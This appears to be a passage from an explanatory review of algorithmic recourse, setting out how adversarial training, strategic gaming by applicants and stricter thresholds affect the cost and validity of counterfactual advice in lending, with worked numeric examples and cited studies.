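Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who could get a loan either by earning €5,000 more a year and having one loan fewer, or by stating on the form that she has two more pets than she does. To separate such cases, he defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that gets a different decision and that the model misclassifies. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different decision, whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

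Browne and Swift regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. Freiesleben replies that a perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies anything, but would still have counterfactuals.

Adversarial training does not apply this test, because it assigns each person's true outcome to every profile within the training radius. The test is also hard to apply to loans, because nobody knows whether an applicant would repay if she had a different profile.

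Simulated data avoid this problem, since the researcher decides what causes what. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) used four such datasets to compare ordinary recourse, which aims at approval, with recourse that aims to improve the true outcome. In the three datasets where people could game the model, almost nobody who followed the ordinary advice improved their true outcome. For applicants to a programming job, for example, the ordinary advice was to add activity to their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or work experience.

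The better advice took more effort, but it was also more likely to still work if the model was replaced. Other models with similar accuracy, fitted to the same data, rarely accepted people who had followed the ordinary advice, but they accepted those who had improved almost as often as the original model did. These results assume that the recourse method uses correct causal knowledge, which lenders seldom have.

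Gaming can also stop working when many people do it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that if many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it no longer predicts skill, and a refitted model may give it no weight. They therefore caution against ordinary counterfactual advice and recommend changing only features that cause the outcome.

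### Do robust models give more plausible advice?

If adversarial training mainly removed ways to game the model, the remaining recommendations should look more like real members of the favoured class. There is good evidence of this for images. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports that a robust classifier produces counterfactual images with strong features of the target class.

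In the bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) measured how adversarial training affects the plausibility of counterfactuals on handwritten digits and the California Housing dataset. Each search for a counterfactual stopped either just past the decision boundary or much further past it, where the model scores the input as typical of the target class. On the digits, adversarial training made both kinds of counterfactual more plausible. The table below gives the housing results, with implausibility measured as the average distance to the 100 nearest members of the target class.

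| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Implausibility just past the boundary | Implausibility further on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| 0.1 | 81.0% | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| 0.3 | 77.1% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

The robust models did better than the standard one near the boundary but worse further on. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the inputs that are most typical under the model away from the real data. Flatter scores might also contribute, since the search then has to go further to reach a confident prediction. The test used one small network and one table, which describes housing districts, not people. But the adversarial term in *Counterfactual Training* made recommendations more plausible on several tables, so the evidence for tables is mixed.

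Plausibility is also only indirect evidence of improvement. Adding activity to a GitHub page works because it makes the profile look just like a skilled programmer's.

### What a stricter rule costs qualified people

A lender that expects gaming can raise its threshold, but honest applicants then have to clear the higher bar too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this effect by the social burden, which is the average cost that people with a good true outcome must pay to be approved:

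social burden of f = average of [ min over x′ with f(x′) = approve of c(x, x′) ], over people with y = repay

The measure counts the cost of recourse as zero for people the model already approves. It also includes the cost for people who would find it too high and give up.

Suppose that raising one's apparent chance of repayment by 0.1 costs 0.5, and that approval is worth 1. People will then raise their apparent chance by up to 0.2, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 approves everyone who started at 0.3 or above. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, it approves only those who started at 0.5 or above, as it would have done at the original threshold without gaming. But someone at 0.6 who would have repaid anyway now faces a cost of 0.5 to get approved, when before there was none. For someone at 0.4 who would also have repaid, the cost rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so she gives up.

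Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general under their assumptions. Any classifier that is more accurate than the threshold of 0.5 when applicants game it also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that moving to a profile with a higher chance of repayment always takes effort, and that moving to a still higher one takes more. It also holds each person's true outcome fixed, so effort never changes whether someone would repay. The result therefore covers the burden of defending against gaming, but not any benefit from real improvement.

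The burden can also differ between groups. If the same change costs one group κ times as much as another, and qualified people in both groups have the same features, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the better-off group's burden. With κ = 1.5, a rule that doubles the better-off group's burden from 0.2 to 0.4 also doubles the gap, from 0.1 to 0.2. Under a mild condition on the costs, a higher threshold widens the gap even when costs are equal, if qualified people in one group tend to have features that make them look riskier.

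The second pattern appears in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the threshold widened the gap between the two groups at every cost per point that Milli and colleagues tried. They assumed these costs rather than measuring them.

Adversarial training can also raise the social burden when most people default, because it then moves the boundary towards the favoured class. When most people repay, it can lower the burden.

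### How offering recourse can raise errors

Recourse can also be too easy, even when people act on it in good faith. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's error rate before and after refused applicants follow its advice. In the compliant case, an applicant who reaches a new profile becomes as likely to repay as others with that profile. In the defiant case, her chance of repaying doesn't change. The paper proves that if the classifier was as accurate as possible beforehand, recourse that moves people just to the decision boundary raises the error rate in both cases.

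The example has two equally common Gaussian groups and an initial error rate of about 12%. Half of all people are refused, and everyone who is refused moves to the boundary and gets approved.

- In the compliant case, half of the people who moved now repay and half default. Those defaults are errors for 25% of the population. Adding the 6% whom the classifier had wrongly approved from the start gives 31%.
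- In the defiant case, the classifier approves everyone while half the population still defaults, so the error rate is 50%.

In the compliant case, the share of people who would repay rises from 50% to 69%, a gain for many of them that the error rate doesn't capture. But the lender's default rate on approved loans also rises, from 12% to 31%.

In the compliant case, more demanding recourse would avoid the extra errors. If refused people had to reach a profile with a 90% chance of repayment, only 5% of the population would be new defaulters, and the total error rate would be 11%, slightly lower than without recourse. In the defiant case, people would work harder to reach the higher target, but the error rate would stay at 50%.

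Fokkema and colleagues also consider a lender that plans ahead. In the defiant case, its best response is to move the boundary back as far as people are willing to move. It then approves the same people as it would without recourse, but some of them are worse off because they have to make an effort first.

On the Adult data, recourse usually raised the error rate. With the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues, the error rate rose from 16% to between 27% and 38% for neural networks, but fell from 15% to 5% for one tree-based model. True outcomes after recourse are unknown, so Fokkema and colleagues simulated them with a second model and assumed the compliant case. The experiment therefore cannot show whether real people would have improved.

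### One feature that matters and one that does not

An example with two features shows that the same rise in cost can be worthwhile for one person but wasted for another. Suppose savings make people more able to repay, while regular phone top-ups are only a sign of that ability, so buying them more regularly doesn't improve a person's finances.

The numbers come from the earlier example with unequal variances, and savings is the feature that varies more. Standard training gives savings a weight of 1 and regularity a weight of 10, while ℓ2 training at a radius of 0.63 gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.385.

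The first applicant has the average defaulter's features, −1 for savings and −0.4 for regularity. The log-odds of repayment given savings alone are twice the savings value, so about 12% of people with her savings repay. The table shows her shortest ℓ2 route to the boundary under each model.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in savings | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Rise in regularity | 0.50 | 0.63 |
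| Recourse cost (ℓ2) | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Average chance of repaying with the new savings | 13% | 41% |

Under the standard model, she can get the loan almost entirely by changing her top-ups. The robust model doubles the cost, but most of the increase goes into savings, which do help her repay. Her chance of repaying is lower than these averages, because her irregular top-ups suggest that she is less able to repay than others with the same savings.

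Part of her cost is still wasted under the robust model. If the lender ignored top-ups, she would need to change only her savings, raising them by 1.00. That would cost slightly less than recourse under the robust model and bring the average chance of repaying to 50%. However, the lender's clean accuracy would be 84.1%, compared with 90.2% for the robust model and 98.7% for the standard one.

The second applicant also has savings of −1, but her regularity is 0.4. Her log-odds of repaying are 2 × (−1) + 20 × 0.4 = 6, a chance of 99.8%. The standard model approves her. The robust model gives her a score of −0.35 and refuses her, and she must move 0.55 to reach the boundary. She was already almost certain to repay, so having to make this change is purely a burden to her.

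Recourse cost rises by 0.54 for the first applicant and 0.55 for the second. The robust model rejects 9.8% of people who would repay, up from 1.3%. When cost is measured by ℓ2 distance, the social burden rises from about 0.001 to 0.037.

Adversarial training moved weight towards savings here because savings vary more, not because they cause repayment. It can also move weight towards features that don't cause the outcome. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) study linear regression in which some features determine the outcome and others are only correlated with those features. They find that ℓ1 and ℓ2 training increase the weight on the correlated features, because this forces an attacker to spread a fixed budget over more features. ℓ∞ training does so only if the correlated features have a larger scale.

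Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the true weights are 1 and 0, and the noise has variance 1. Under the formula, ℓ2 training at a radius of about 0.37 changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.25. If the lender approves scores above 0, an applicant at −1 on both features can get approved by raising only the second, useless feature by slightly more than 3. The standard model would have ignored that change, so in this case adversarial training creates a way to game the model.

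### What distance cannot tell

A recourse cost of 1.04 doesn't measure how much of the change improves the applicant's prospects, or whether those prospects needed improving. To find out, a lender would need to know which features affect repayment and by how much, and whether changing one feature changes others. It would also need to know how hard each change is for the applicant, since a unit of savings may take years to add and a unit of top-ups a week.

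*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) shows that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations, the rules by which each feature depends on its causes. With only a diagram of what causes what, their method can still estimate the average effect of an action on similar people.

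Past loan records may not be enough to work out even the diagram. In the example with savings and top-ups, suppose that regular top-ups made people able to repay, and that savings were only a sign of that ability. The records would look the same, because in both versions the two features are unrelated among people with the same outcome. Standard and adversarial training would each produce the same weights as before, and the first applicant's recourse would still cost 0.50 and 1.04. But the 0.82 rise in savings that the robust model requires would not make the applicant more able to repay, while following the standard model's lower-cost advice about top-ups would. To tell the two versions apart, the lender would need evidence from people who changed one of the features, ideally in a randomised trial that recorded whether they repaid.
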